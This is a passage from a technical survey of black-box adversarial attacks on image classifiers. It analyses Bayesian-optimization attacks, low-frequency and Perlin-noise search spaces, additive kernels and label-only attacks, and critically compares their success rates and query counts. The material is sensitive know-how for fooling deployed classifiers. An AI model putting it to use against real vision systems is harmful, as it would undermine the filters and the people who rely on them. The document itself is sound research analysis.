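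Shukla and colleagues then varied the search dimension over 9, 16, 64, 100, 256 and 784, the last being the full image. Both ends of the range did worse than the sizes in between. They suggest that Bayesian optimization needs more queries to find a successful perturbation at 784, and that there may be few successful perturbations to find at 9. A 3 by 3 grid has only 512 patterns of plus and minus, so an attacker with a few hundred queries could try a large share of them without a surrogate. Failure at that size points to a shortage of adversarial examples, much as Guo and colleagues saw when they cut the ImageNet search to 147 variables.

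### A Fourier space for the l2 limit

Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes*, extended the attack to classifiers that return only a label. They kept the grid and nearest-neighbour copying for l-infinity limits. For l2 limits they replaced the grid with low-frequency waves from the Fourier transform, a close relative of the cosine transform that uses both sine and cosine waves. The inverse transform turns the strengths $X[u,v]$ of the waves into a perturbation of $d$ by $d$ pixels:

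$$\delta[i,j]=\frac1d\sum_{u=0}^{d-1}\sum_{v=0}^{d-1}X[u,v]\,\exp\!\left[\sqrt{-1}\,\frac{2\pi}{d}\,(ui+vj)\right]$$

Small values of $u$ and $v$ correspond to low-frequency waves. The attack sets $X[u,v]$ to zero outside a small square of low frequencies and searches only over the entries inside it. The real parts control the cosine waves and the imaginary parts control the sine waves. The attacker can drop either set to halve the search dimension.

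They paired each mapping with the norm it preserves. For example, a search might use just two values, 0.6 and 0.8, to perturb a picture of 2 by 2 pixels. The larger value is 0.8, and the l2 length is $\sqrt{0.36+0.64}=1$. Copying each value down a column gives two rows of 0.6 and 0.8. The largest change is still 0.8, but the l2 length grows to 1.41 because every value appears twice. If the two values are instead the strengths of the constant pattern and of a wave that alternates between columns, the formula gives two rows of 0.7 and −0.1. The l2 length is still 1, but the largest change falls to 0.7. When the mapping matches the norm, an attacker can clip the searched values to the limit and know that the full perturbation obeys it too.

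Shukla and colleagues tested the pairing on ResNet-50 with a budget of 1,000 queries, using only the model's predicted labels. They set the l2 limit at 20, four times the usual 5. Changing every pixel value by 0.05, the l-infinity limit, gives a perturbation with an l2 length close to 20, so the two limits allow roughly the same total change.

| Search space | Success rate, l2 limit 20 | Success rate, l-infinity limit 0.05 |
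|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency Fourier waves | 66.67% | 59.16% |
| Coarse grid with copying | 59.54% | 67.48% |
| Random vectors | 33.33% | not tested |

Each mapping does better by seven or eight points under the norm it preserves. These gaps are probably real, though each rate has a standard error of at least 1.5 points because each test used at most 1,000 pictures. Cosine waves alone reached 64.38% and sine waves alone 63.74%, too close to the 66.67% reached with both to settle whether combining them helps. The search dimension of the 66.67% run is uncertain because the paper gives it as 864 in one comparison and 972 in another.

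Shukla and colleagues suggest that each mapping does better under one limit because it preserves that norm, but this can't be the whole explanation. Copying into blocks of equal size multiplies every l2 length by the same constant, which an attacker can divide out. The shape of the perturbation probably matters as well. A wave that peaks at 0.05 changes the average pixel by only about 0.03, so it leaves part of the allowance unused under an l-infinity limit. Changing every pixel by the same amount has no such advantage under an l2 limit, and the sharp edges between blocks add high frequencies, which may increase the l2 length without raising the objective much.

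When Shukla and colleagues searched over combinations of 972 random noise patterns instead of low-frequency waves, the success rate halved, which suggests that smooth patterns help beyond making the search smaller. Under the linear approximation, the most an attacker can gain within an l2 limit of $\epsilon$ is $\epsilon$ times the length of the part of the gradient that lies inside the search space. A random 972-dimensional subspace of the 150,528-dimensional image space captures on average only about 8% of the gradient's length. The low-frequency waves must capture considerably more, because the attack succeeds twice as often with them, using about the same number of variables.

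Some attacks that don't use Bayesian optimization still search low-frequency spaces. *GSBA^K* (2025), a score-based attack, samples random noise from the lowest 9,408 of the 150,528 frequencies in a 224 by 224 image. That is nearly ten times as many dimensions as the largest grid in Bayes-Attack, but GSBA^K only samples from the space, so it has no length scales to fit.

### Patterns set by four numbers

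Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, took the reduction much further and described a whole perturbation with four numbers. They used procedural noise, the formulas with which graphics programmers generate textures such as clouds or marble. Perlin noise, the more successful of the two types they tried, places random slopes on a regular lattice and blends them into a smooth random surface $p$. The full pattern is

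$$G(x,y)=\sin\!\Big(2\pi\varphi\sum_{n=1}^{\Omega}p\big(2^{n-1}x/\lambda_x,\;2^{n-1}y/\lambda_y\big)\Big)$$

The wavelengths $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ stretch the surface horizontally and vertically. The number of octaves $\Omega$, from 1 to 4, adds layers of finer detail. The sine turns the surface into bands, and a larger $\varphi$ makes the bands thinner. Bayesian optimization can easily search over these four variables.

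Many of these patterns fool a classifier without any search. Co and colleagues added 1,000 random Perlin patterns to 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with an l-infinity limit of 16 brightness steps out of 256 (about 0.06). Inception-v3 mislabelled 22.3% of the original pictures and about 27% with uniform random noise of the same size. It mislabelled 57.7% with the median Perlin pattern and 73.2% with the best one.

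The Bayesian optimization attack then searches for a separate pattern for each picture, using a Gaussian process with the Matérn-5/2 kernel and expected improvement to lower the probability of the true class. The baselines include L-BFGS with estimated gradients, which restarts from a random point whenever it gets stuck, and Bandits, the attack from *Prior Convictions*, which searches a far larger space.

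| Attack on Inception-v3 | Query budget | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, Bayesian optimization | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 |
| Perlin, Bayesian optimization | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 100 | 71.7% | 19.8 |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 1,000 | 86.5% | 70.1 |
| Perlin, random parameters | 1,000 | 91.6% | 36.3 |
| Bandits | 100 | 36.7% | 29.0 |
| Bandits | 1,000 | 73.6% | 224 |
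| Bandits | 10,000 | 96.9% | 888 |

An average of seven queries is remarkable, but it is mostly due to the patterns. Random parameters reached 91.6% without a surrogate, and the surrogate's contribution was to reach that rate in fewer queries. Co and colleagues describe this as a fivefold saving, but they compare an average of 7.0 queries under a budget of 100 with 36.3 under a budget of 1,000. With equal budgets, the saving is a little over fourfold. They give no success rate for random parameters at 100 queries, so the table doesn't show how many more images the attack would succeed on with a surrogate under a tight budget.

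With Gabor noise, another texture formula with four parameters, random selection fooled the classifier on 86.1% of the pictures within 1,000 queries, compared with 83.6% for Bayesian optimization. But random selection took 62.2 queries on average, while Bayesian optimization took 10.9.

The success rate also levels off. Raising the Bayesian budget from 100 to 1,000 queries added only 1.2 percentage points, which Co and colleagues attribute to the limited range of patterns that four parameters can produce. Given 10,000 queries, the Bandits attack overtook the Perlin attack. Adding parameters would widen the range of patterns, but Co and colleagues warn that the average pattern might then fool the classifier on fewer images.

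An attacker can also search once and reuse the result. Bayesian optimization used 50 pictures to find a single Perlin pattern, and Inception-v3 misclassified 71.4% of 5,000 other pictures with this pattern added. The search settled within 100 evaluations, each using one query per training picture, so it took at most about 5,000 queries. Attacking each new picture then takes one query.

The method suits only untargeted attacks, because an attacker has little control over which wrong label appears. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the classifier assigned no single label to more than 10% of the perturbed pictures. Co and colleagues add that low-frequency patterns seem more visible to people than high-frequency ones at the same norm. This concern also applies to Bayes-Attack's coarse grids, whose blocks can be dozens of pixels wide. Neither the l2 nor the l-infinity limit accounts for this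 difference in visibility.

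## What do an additive kernel and a learned resolution add?

A CIFAR-10 perturbation on a grid of 14 by 14 cells with three colour channels still has 588 values, almost thirty times the 20 or so that plain Bayesian optimization usually handles. Ru and colleagues' basic attack, GP-BO, runs the usual loop on such a grid and enlarges each proposal by bilinear interpolation, a smooth method that did worse than plain copying in the MNIST tests of Shukla and colleagues. They try to close the gap with two further attacks. ADDGP-BO uses a different kernel on the same grid, and GP-BO-auto-dr lets the surrogate choose the grid size without changing the kernel.

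### A sum of smaller functions

ADDGP-BO assumes that the objective is a sum of $M$ functions, each of which depends on its own group of variables:

$$y(\delta)=\sum_{j=1}^{M} y^{(j)}\big(\delta^{(A_j)}\big)$$

Here $A_j$ lists the variables in group $j$, and every variable belongs to exactly one group. If each of the $M$ functions has its own Gaussian process, independent of the others, their sum is also a Gaussian process, and its kernel is the sum of the group kernels:

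$$k(\delta,\delta')=\sum_{j=1}^{M} k^{(j)}\big(\delta^{(A_j)},\delta'^{(A_j)}\big)$$

An ordinary Matérn kernel gives two perturbations a high covariance only if they are close in every variable that matters. Under the additive kernel, two perturbations that agree on one group of variables get that group's full contribution to their covariance, however much they differ elsewhere. Each query therefore gives the surrogate some information about distant perturbations.

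The idea came from work on regression. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011) introduced a kernel with separate terms for single variables, pairs, triples and so on, and the model learned from the data how much variation to assign to each. The results depended heavily on the data set. Single variables accounted for 71% of the variation in a data set on concrete, while interactions among six variables accounted for 96% in one called pima. In a two-variable test, a model trained only on points from a small L-shaped region correctly predicted a peak far from all of them.

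In *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models*, Kandasamy, Schneider and Póczos (2015) applied additive kernels to the choice of queries. They divided the variables into groups that don't overlap, and Ru and colleagues do the same.

### What three queries can teach

Suppose an attack has four variables in two groups of two. Each variable runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is the largest change allowed. The attacker has made three queries.

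| First pair | Second pair | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | −4 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | −3 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | −2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | not yet queried |

Compared with the first query, the second changes only the first pair and gains 1, and the third changes only the second pair and gains 2. If the objective is a sum over the two pairs, making both changes must gain 3, so the fourth perturbation must score −1. An additive surrogate predicts exactly −1 with zero standard deviation, whatever its length scales. Durrande, Ginsbourger and Roustant (2011), in *Additive Covariance Kernels for High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Modeling*, prove that under any additive kernel, the values at three corners of a rectangle determine the value at the fourth.

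A plain Matérn-5/2 kernel with a length scale of 2 and a prior variance of 1 gives a much less certain prediction. When the three results are centered by subtracting their average of −3, it predicts −2.36 for the fourth perturbation, with a standard deviation of 0.75. This predicted value is worse than the best result so far because the plain kernel doesn't assume that the two gains add up.

The additive surrogate can be certain and wrong when the groups interact. Suppose the first three queries had all returned −4 and the fourth perturbation would return +0.5, because the classifier is fooled only when both changes are present. The surrogate would predict −4 for the fourth, again with a standard deviation of zero, so the attacker would have no reason to query it. If the attacker queried it anyway, no additive function would fit all four answers. Durrande and colleagues show that the matrix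 $K$ then has no inverse. Adding a tiny number to its diagonal makes it invertible, but the surrogate would still spread the discrepancy of 4.5 over the four points and miss each by about 1.1.

Putting the second and fourth variables in the same group would solve the problem, because the kernel does not restrict how variables within a group interact. The way the variables are split into groups therefore determines which interactions the surrogate can learn.

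Durrande and colleagues also tested functions whose variation was half additive and half not, with ten observations per variable. As the number of variables grew, the surrogate with an ordinary kernel soon explained almost nothing, while the additive one still captured the additive half. An attacker has far less data, with only 1.7 queries per variable for a budget of 1,000 queries over 588 variables.

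### Searching one group at a time

The classifier returns only the total, never the contribution of a single group, but the surrogate can still estimate each contribution. The objective of group $j$ has its own mean and variance:

$$\mu^{(j)} = \mathbf{k}^{(j)\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \big(\sigma^{(j)}\big)^2 = k^{(j)}\big(\delta^{(A_j)},\delta^{(A_j)}\big) - \mathbf{k}^{(j)\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}^{(j)}$$

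The vector $\mathbf{k}^{(j)}$ holds the covariances between the candidate and the earlier queries, computed on group $j$ alone. The matrix $K$ still uses the full additive kernel, so the other groups act like noise on the measurements. The surrogate has to invert $K$ only once for all the groups.

In the example with the three different answers, suppose each group has half the prior variance. For the first pair, the surrogate's mean is −0.25 at (1, −1) and 0.75 at (1, 1). For the second pair, the means are −0.75 and 1.25. Picking the better setting of each pair separately gives 0.75 + 1.25 = 2, and adding back the average of −3 gives −1, as before.

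The upper confidence bound needs a small change before it splits in the same way. The mean of the objective is the sum of the group means, but its standard deviation is the square root of a variance that mixes all the groups. With an additive kernel and the ordinary score, the attacker would still have to search all the variables at once. Kandasamy and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation of the sum with the sum of the groups' standard deviations:

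$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\mu^{(j)}\big(\delta^{(A_j)}\big)+\kappa\,\sigma^{(j)}\big(\delta^{(A_j)}\big)\Big]$$

The brackets share no variables, so the attacker can maximize each one separately and combine the best values into the next query. With ten possible values per variable, a full search in the example would require scoring 10,000 combinations, while searching the two pairs separately would require 200.

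The new score exaggerates uncertainty. In the example, the surrogate's standard deviation at the fourth perturbation should be zero because the value there is known exactly, but each group has a standard deviation of 0.44, and the score adds them to get 0.87. This happens because each query returns only the sum of the two groups' functions, so raising one function by a constant and lowering the other by the same amount would leave every answer unchanged. Kandasamy and colleagues argued that the method's loss is still guaranteed to grow only linearly with the number of variables, but they later acknowledged an error in the proof.

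### Choosing the groups

The attacker doesn't know which variables interact. There are three ways to split four variables into two pairs, but more than $10^{600}$ ways to split 588 variables into 12 groups of 49. Ru and colleagues use a shortcut from Kandasamy and colleagues. Every 40 queries, the attack draws 20 random splits, fits the surrogate with each one, and keeps the split with the highest marginal likelihood. This takes no extra queries because every fit uses the same past answers.

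The marginal likelihood can detect a bad split in principle. When the classifier is fooled only if both changes are made together, a surrogate that separates the second and fourth variables assigns the four answers a very low likelihood, and one that groups them does not. But the method compares only 20 random splits at a time. The best of 20 ranks on average at about the 95th percentile of all splits, so the "learned" split is a mildly selected random one. The method also regroups only a few times, because the median successful run of ADDGP-BO took 154 queries on CIFAR-10, enough for three regroupings, and 46 on MNIST, enough for one.

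The groups themselves are large.

| Data set | Search grid | Variables | Groups | Variables per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14 × 14 × 1 | 196 | 12 | about 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14 × 14 × 3 | 588 | 12 | 49 |
| ImageNet | 48 × 48 × 3 | 6,912 | 27 | 256 |

Only the MNIST groups stay under the usual limit of 20 variables. Each ImageNet group has more variables than the whole MNIST search. Even if every variable could take only its two extreme values, one CIFAR-10 group would have about $6\times10^{14}$ settings and one ImageNet group about $10^{77}$. Splitting the variables into groups makes the next query much easier to find than searching over all of them at once, but the optimizer can still only find a good candidate, with no guarantee that it is the best.

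Kandasamy and colleagues recommend groups of 3 to 12 variables. They tested the choice on artificial functions with known groups. With ten variables in three true groups of three, the surrogate given the true groups did best, and one that put each variable in its own group did poorly. But with 24 variables in two true groups of 11, surrogates with smaller, wrong groups beat the one given the true groups. Large groups make the kernel hard to fit with little data and the acquisition function hard to maximize, and in this experiment those problems hurt performance more than a wrong split did.

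They found much the same on two practical problems that need not be additive. One was fitting a 20-variable astrophysical model in which only nine variables mattered, and the other was tuning 22 thresholds in a face detector. Groups of up to five or six variables did best, and every additive version beat the plain kernel except single-variable groups on the face detector. Their largest test had 120 variables, so their results offer little guidance for a search over 6,912.

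### Letting the surrogate choose the grid

GP-BO-auto-dr addresses the choice of search dimension, which earlier attacks fixed in advance or found by trial and error. Ru and colleagues suspected that the best value depends on the image. They tested this by running GP-BO on five CIFAR-10 images with grids from 6 by 6 to 18 by 18 cells, each with three colour channels, and tried to reach all nine wrong classes for each image. The grid with the highest success rate differed between images. Even for one airplane image, the 8 by 8 grid needed the fewest queries for two of four target classes, while other grids were faster for the other two.

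With nine attacks per image, one extra success raises the success rate by 11 percentage points, so some of the differences between images are probably due to chance. Still, no single grid was reliably best in the test. Trying every grid would use up the query budget, so the attacker has to choose one based on the queries already made.

The surrogate can make this choice because each past query pairs a full-sized perturbation with the classifier's response. The attack repeats four steps every 40 queries.

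1. Take all past perturbations at full image size, with their objective values.
2. Shrink each perturbation to every candidate grid, which gives one data set per grid with identical answers.
3. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each data set and record its highest marginal likelihood.
4. Continue the attack on the grid with the highest value.

The reasoning is ordinary Bayesian model comparison. The probability of a grid size $d^r$ given the data $D$ is

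$$p(d^r\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid d^r)\,p(d^r)$$

Ru and colleagues give every grid size the same prior probability, so they compare sizes by $p(D\mid d^r)$, the probability of the answers under that grid. Computing it exactly would require averaging over all possible length scales, so they use the best-fitting ones instead. The determinant term of the marginal likelihood still penalizes surrogates that are too flexible, but this shortcut doesn't penalize tuning the length scales to the data.

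Reusing the queries also has a drawback. A perturbation drawn on a 14 by 14 grid contains detail that a 6 by 6 grid can't represent, so the coarser surrogate is fitted to a blurred copy of what the classifier received. If the lost detail affected the classifier's outputs, the coarse grid will fit badly. That poor fit correctly reflects those queries, but it doesn't directly measure how well a search on the coarse grid would go.

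### What each remedy gained

For the main test, Ru and colleagues drew 50 correctly classified images from each of three data sets. All attacks were targeted and score-based, under an l-infinity limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On the two small data sets they attacked each image nine times, once for every wrong class, which made 450 attacks per data set. On ImageNet they chose one random target per image, which made 50 attacks. The query budget was 1,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on ImageNet.

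GP-BO and ADDGP-BO searched the grids listed above. On ImageNet, both attacks enlarged the 48 by 48 grid to 96 by 96 and then to the full 299 by 299 pixels. GP-BO-auto-dr could choose any grid from 6 by 6 cells up to 28 by 28 on MNIST, 32 by 32 on CIFAR-10 and 60 by 60 on ImageNet. The median counts below cover successful attacks only.

| Data set | Measure | GP-BO | GP-BO-auto-dr | ADDGP-BO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
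| MNIST | Success rate | 82% | 98% | 97% |
| MNIST | Median queries | 42 | 75 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | Success rate | 72% | 87% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median queries | 141 | 159 | 154 |
| ImageNet | Success rate | 16% | 32% | 60% |
| ImageNet | Median queries | 1,113 | 922 | 1,247 |

The additive kernel and the learned grid each added about 15 points on the small data sets. On ImageNet, the additive kernel did almost twice as well as the learned grid, and all three attacks beat the rival methods in the same test. But the ImageNet percentages come from only 50 attacks per method, of which GP-BO succeeded in 8, GP-BO-auto-dr in 16 and ADDGP-BO in 30. With 50 attacks, a success rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 74%. ADDGP-BO's lead over the other two is too large to be luck, but GP-BO-auto-dr's lead over GP-BO is less certain.

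The best of these attacks needed more than 1,200 queries for a typical ImageNet success. The results within a few hundred queries come from smaller images, where half of ADDGP-BO's successes took at most 154 queries on CIFAR-10 and 46 on MNIST.

Ru and colleagues also compared the plain and additive kernels on several fixed grids, using seven MNIST images and 27 CIFAR-10 images.

| Data set | Search dimension | GP-BO success | ADDGP-BO success | GP-BO median queries | ADDGP-BO median queries |
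|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 196 | 92% | 98% | 53 | 34 |
| MNIST | 256 | 97% | 100% | 50 | 42 |
| MNIST | 784 | 98% | 100% | 201 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 192 | 52% | 75% | 48 | 140 |
| CIFAR-10 | 588 | 81% | 90% | 142 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 768 | 83% | 87% | 280 | 168 |

The additive kernel did better at every size, but on CIFAR-10 its lead in success rate shrank from 23 percentage points at 192 variables to 4 at 768, even though it is meant to help in high dimensions. Group size may explain this. With twelve groups, each group has 16 variables in the smallest search, which is close to what Bayesian optimization can handle, and 64 in the largest.

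The plain attack also appears to have got stuck on the smallest grid. It succeeded in 52% of attacks, always within 314 queries, and the remaining 686 queries of the budget produced no further successes. ADDGP-BO was still finding adversarial examples on that grid after almost 900 queries. On the larger grids, the additive kernel's advantage is mainly speed. With all 784 MNIST pixels as variables, the attack needed a median of 57 queries with the additive kernel and 201 with the plain one.

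This second table also casts doubt on part of the gain from learning the grid. In the main test, GP-BO used 14 by 14 cells because AutoZOOM's designers had recommended that size. On the seven MNIST images, GP-BO rose from 92% with 14 by 14 cells to 97% with 16 by 16 cells and 98% with the full 28 by 28 pixels. A larger fixed grid might therefore have produced some of the main test's rise from 82% to 98% without any learning. On CIFAR-10, going from 588 to 768 variables gained the plain attack only 2 points, so the small fixed grid less easily explains the 15 points that GP-BO-auto-dr gained there.

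ADDGP-BO always used a fixed grid and GP-BO-auto-dr always used a plain kernel. Ru and colleagues don't report an attack that combines the two.

### Does the gain come from the sum or from the learned groups?

Ru and colleagues conclude from the ImageNet result that an additive surrogate "together with decomposition learning" is very effective in high dimensions, but their experiments don't separate the two parts. They compare ADDGP-BO, which uses marginal likelihood to split the variables into groups, with a version that groups variables by how much their values changed over the last five queries. On 20 CIFAR-10 images with nine targets each, the first succeeded on 94% of attacks and the second on 87%. This suggests that the way of choosing groups matters somewhat, but both versions adapt the split to past queries. The experiments lack the obvious control, which is to keep one random split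 for the whole attack.

The size of the difference is also uncertain, because results on such small sets of images vary a lot. The same attack with the same settings succeeded in 94% of attacks on these 20 images, 90% on the 27 images of the fixed-grid test and 87% on the 50 images of the main test. Changing only the images moved the success rate as much as changing the grouping rule did.

Kandasamy and colleagues ran the missing control on other problems and found that choosing the best of a few random splits was only slightly better than keeping one fixed split or drawing a new random one at each step. Ziomek and Bou-Ammar (2023), in *Are Random Decompositions all we need in High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation?*, argue that learning the split can do harm, because the queries cover only part of the search space and the function may look additive there but not be additive elsewhere. They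 demonstrate this on a function of two variables with a high peak in one corner that depends on both at once. Starting from points in the opposite region, a method that learned its groups treated the variables as independent and stayed at a lower peak. Their own method, which draws new random pairs at every step regardless of the data, found the higher one. It also beat earlier methods on a broad set of benchmarks.

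An attacker's data are similarly local, since the surrogate directs most queries to places that already look promising. But the warning doesn't directly apply, because Ziomek and Bou-Ammar use a tree of overlapping pairs, whereas Ru and colleagues use large groups without overlap, which can represent far more complicated interactions within each group.

A wrong split may also do little damage. In *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Tree-Structured Additive Models*, Han, Arora and Scarlett tested their method on a function whose true structure it couldn't represent. The method learned the structure poorly but remained competitive at finding high values. They attribute this to the other kernel settings, which can adjust to make up for a wrong connection. They also argue that a simpler model is preferable when there are few samples, because a more expressive one is harder to fit.

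The split should matter little under a small perturbation limit, because the objective is then roughly linear in the perturbation. A linear function is a sum of one-variable functions, so it is additive under every split, and a random split is as good as any other. Enlarging the grid by interpolation doesn't change this, because interpolation is linear. The split can matter only through the nonlinear part of the objective, which matters more at MNIST's limit of 0.3 than at 0.05.

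The additive attack also explores more than the plain one at the same multiplier, because it adds up the groups' standard deviations. Ru and colleagues didn't test this difference. If $M$ groups are equally uncertain and independent, the true standard deviation of their sum is $\sqrt{M}$ times that of one group, but the additive score uses $M$ times. The score therefore overstates the uncertainty by a factor of up to 3.5 with the 12 groups used on CIFAR-10, and up to 5.2 with the 27 used on ImageNet. In that case, the multiplier of 2 that Ru and colleagues chose for all their attacks acts more like 7 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

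Putting more weight on uncertainty also pushes the search more strongly toward the edge of the allowed range, where the best perturbations under an l-infinity limit tend to lie. This could explain some of ADDGP-BO's lead, and running GP-BO with a larger multiplier would be an easy way to check.

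## What can the surrogate learn when only the label comes back?

The additive kernel and the learned grid both rely on scores that change from one query to the next. When the classifier returns only a label, almost every query gives the same answer. Shukla and colleagues nevertheless fitted a Gaussian process to such answers in their 2021 attack, the label-only Bayes attack. Its objective is

$$f(\delta)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the predicted label of } x+\delta \text{ is not } y\\ -1 & \text{if it is still } y\end{cases}$$

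The attack starts with five random perturbations, then runs the same loop as Bayes-Attack with the Matérn-5/2 kernel and expected improvement. It stops when the objective first equals 0.

### What the surrogate predicts before the first success

Every answer before the first success is −1, and the first 0 ends the attack, so the surrogate is only ever fitted to −1s. Its prior mean is a constant fitted to the data, which is therefore −1. The predicted value elsewhere is this constant plus a weighted sum of the differences between the answers and the constant. Those differences are all zero, so the surrogate predicts −1 everywhere.

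The best value so far is also −1. In the formula for expected improvement, $\mu - f^*$ and $z$ are then both zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{EI}(\delta)=\sigma(\delta)\,\varphi(0)=\frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.399\,\sigma(\delta)$$

When only the label comes back, the attack sends each query to the point where the surrogate is most uncertain. That uncertainty depends on where the earlier queries were and on the kernel's settings, so the attack spreads its queries out without learning which direction brings the image closer to a wrong label.

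In the earlier one-variable Gaussian process example, the attacker queried −0.5 and 0.5, then the right-hand edge because the scores were higher on the right. If the first two queries return only an unchanged label, expected improvement is 0.21 at both edges and 0.13 in the middle. With the length scale fixed at 1, the next three queries go to one edge, the other edge and the middle, regardless of the image or classifier.

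The answers don't help fit the length scales either. Because every answer equals the mean, only the term of the marginal likelihood that penalizes flexible surrogates still depends on the settings. For the two queries in the example, the log marginal likelihood is −1.68 at a length scale of 1, −1.26 at 2 and −0.66 at 4, and it keeps rising without limit because identical answers are most probable if the objective is flat. Only the prior that Shukla and colleagues place on the settings stops the length scales from growing indefinitely.

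The objective values are identical throughout the search, because the first different value ends the attack. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the values are identical "in the initial search phase", but argue that the Gaussian process still tracks uncertainty, so the attack will not query a point close to one it has already tried.

The other acquisition functions were found to work equally well, as with Bayes-Attack. When the prediction is flat, the upper confidence bound ranks candidates exactly as expected improvement does. But the probability of improvement is one half at every untried point, and the predicted mean is −1 at all of them, so neither gives the optimizer a reason to choose one point over another. If the fitted constant were slightly above −1, the predicted mean would rise away from earlier queries, and all four acquisition functions would spread the queries out. Otherwise,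 the finding suggests that the choice of the next query hardly mattered.

### How much does spreading the queries help?

Spreading queries out has some value. If the surrogate's length scales are equal and the first query was at one corner of the allowed box, the most uncertain point is the opposite corner, where every sign is reversed. Under the linear approximation, if a pattern lowers the classifier's hidden score objective, its opposite raises it by the same amount, so it makes sense to try the opposite next.

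In a large search space, choosing the most uncertain point should differ little from choosing at random for most of the attack, because random patterns are already far apart. Two random patterns of plus and minus over 972 grid values agree on about half of them, usually between 455 and 517. After five random queries, the attacker could find a pattern that agrees with them on only about 31% of the values on average. After 45, the lowest possible average is about 44%, close to the 50% expected of a new random pattern.

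The starting patterns are strong. Shukla and colleagues draw the values from a standard normal distribution, and clipping at a limit of 0.05 then sets nearly all of them to 0.05 or −0.05, as in Bayes-Attack. They chose this distribution because they expected most values to be near zero and so less visible.

### Results under the l-infinity limit

The main comparison is with Sign-OPT, a label-only attack that searches for the direction in which the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, is closest. Sign-OPT estimates which small changes of direction bring the boundary nearer and adjusts its direction to match. Both attacks had 1,000 queries per picture, and each test used up to 1,000 pictures. The perturbation limit was 0.05 on ImageNet and 0.3 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.05 for untargeted attacks and 0.1 for targeted ones.

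| Target classifier | Goal | Label-only Bayes attack: success | Average queries | Sign-OPT: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | Untargeted | 67.48% | 46 | 10.31% | 660 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | Untargeted | 44.29% | 72 | 7.51% | 706 |
| VGG16-bn (ImageNet) | Untargeted | 78.47% | 34 | 15.85% | 667 |
| MNIST network | Untargeted | 90.35% | 28 | 7.02% | 682 |
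| CIFAR-10 network | Untargeted | 70.38% | 76 | 31.87% | 679 |
| MNIST network | Targeted | 26.23% | 130 | 2.41% | 976 |
| CIFAR-10 network | Targeted | 48.93% | 149 | 3.50% | 938 |

The Bayesian attack succeeded on about five to six and a half times as many ImageNet pictures. If every picture had the same small chance of being misclassified at each query, a success rate of 67% after 1,000 queries would put the average success at about query 400. The actual average on ResNet50 was 46. Many pictures must therefore be vulnerable to a large share of the patterns, and others to almost none. This is what one would expect from an attack that doesn't improve as it goes along.

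Sign-OPT is a weak baseline at a budget of 1,000 queries. *BOSH* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found that a full run on an MNIST picture took about 25,000, so this budget stops it at an early stage. Sign-OPT starts from a large perturbation that already fools the classifier and shrinks it, whereas the Bayesian attack tries perturbations of the permitted size from the first query. With five times the budget, Sign-OPT matched the Bayesian attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it fell short even with 50,000 queries.

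Shukla and colleagues do not compare their attack with RayS, the more relevant competitor. Chen and Gu (2020) had already published *RayS*, a label-only attack designed for the l-infinity limit, and argued that earlier label-only methods performed poorly there because their designers had optimized them for l2. Shukla and colleagues note that RayS is suitable only for l-infinity attacks, which explains its absence from their l2 tests but not from their l-infinity tests, where their own attack has its largest lead.

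### How much of the lead comes from the search space?

For l2 limits, the label-only Bayes attack searches over low-frequency Fourier waves. Because this could help any attack, Shukla and colleagues also ran Sign-OPT in a similar Fourier space, again with 1,000 queries per picture. The table shows success rates at the smallest and largest of their three limits.

| Target classifier | l2 limit | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT in Fourier space | Label-only Bayes attack |
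|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5 | 13.74% | 13.99% | 20.10% |
| Inception-v3 | 5 | 7.13% | 7.13% | 11.39% |
| VGG16-bn | 5 | 19.81% | 21.40% | 24.04% |
| ResNet50 | 20 | 43.51% | 55.97% | 66.67% |
| Inception-v3 | 20 | 22.78% | 34.79% | 39.92% |
| VGG16-bn | 20 | 60.63% | 70.81% | 71.99% |

At the limit of 20, the Fourier space alone closes 54% of the gap between Sign-OPT and the Bayesian attack on ResNet50, 70% on Inception-v3 and 90% on VGG16-bn. The remaining 1.2-point gap on VGG16-bn is within sampling error for 1,000 pictures. At the limit of 5, the Fourier space barely helps Sign-OPT, and the Bayesian attack stays about 3 to 6 points ahead.

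Shukla and colleagues credit the remaining advantage, and especially the lower query counts, to efficient search by Bayesian optimization. The experiment can't establish this, because the two attacks also start in different places, and Sign-OPT has to shrink a large perturbation before it can succeed. The experiment lacks a control attack that draws random points from the same Fourier space at the permitted size, without a surrogate. There is reason to expect this control to do well, because in the Perlin noise tests of Co and colleagues, random parameters eventually fooled the classifier on almost as many images as Bayesian optimization did, even though the surrogate there could learn from scores.

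### Labels compared with scores

In 2019, Shukla and colleagues attacked the same three ImageNet networks under the same l-infinity limit, but with access to scores. With only 200 queries, their attack succeeded on 74.16% of images on ResNet50, 81.60% on Inception-v3 and 62.95% on VGG16-bn. Despite its larger budget, the label-only attack's success rate was 7 percentage points lower on ResNet50 and 37 lower on Inception-v3, but almost 16 higher on VGG16-bn.

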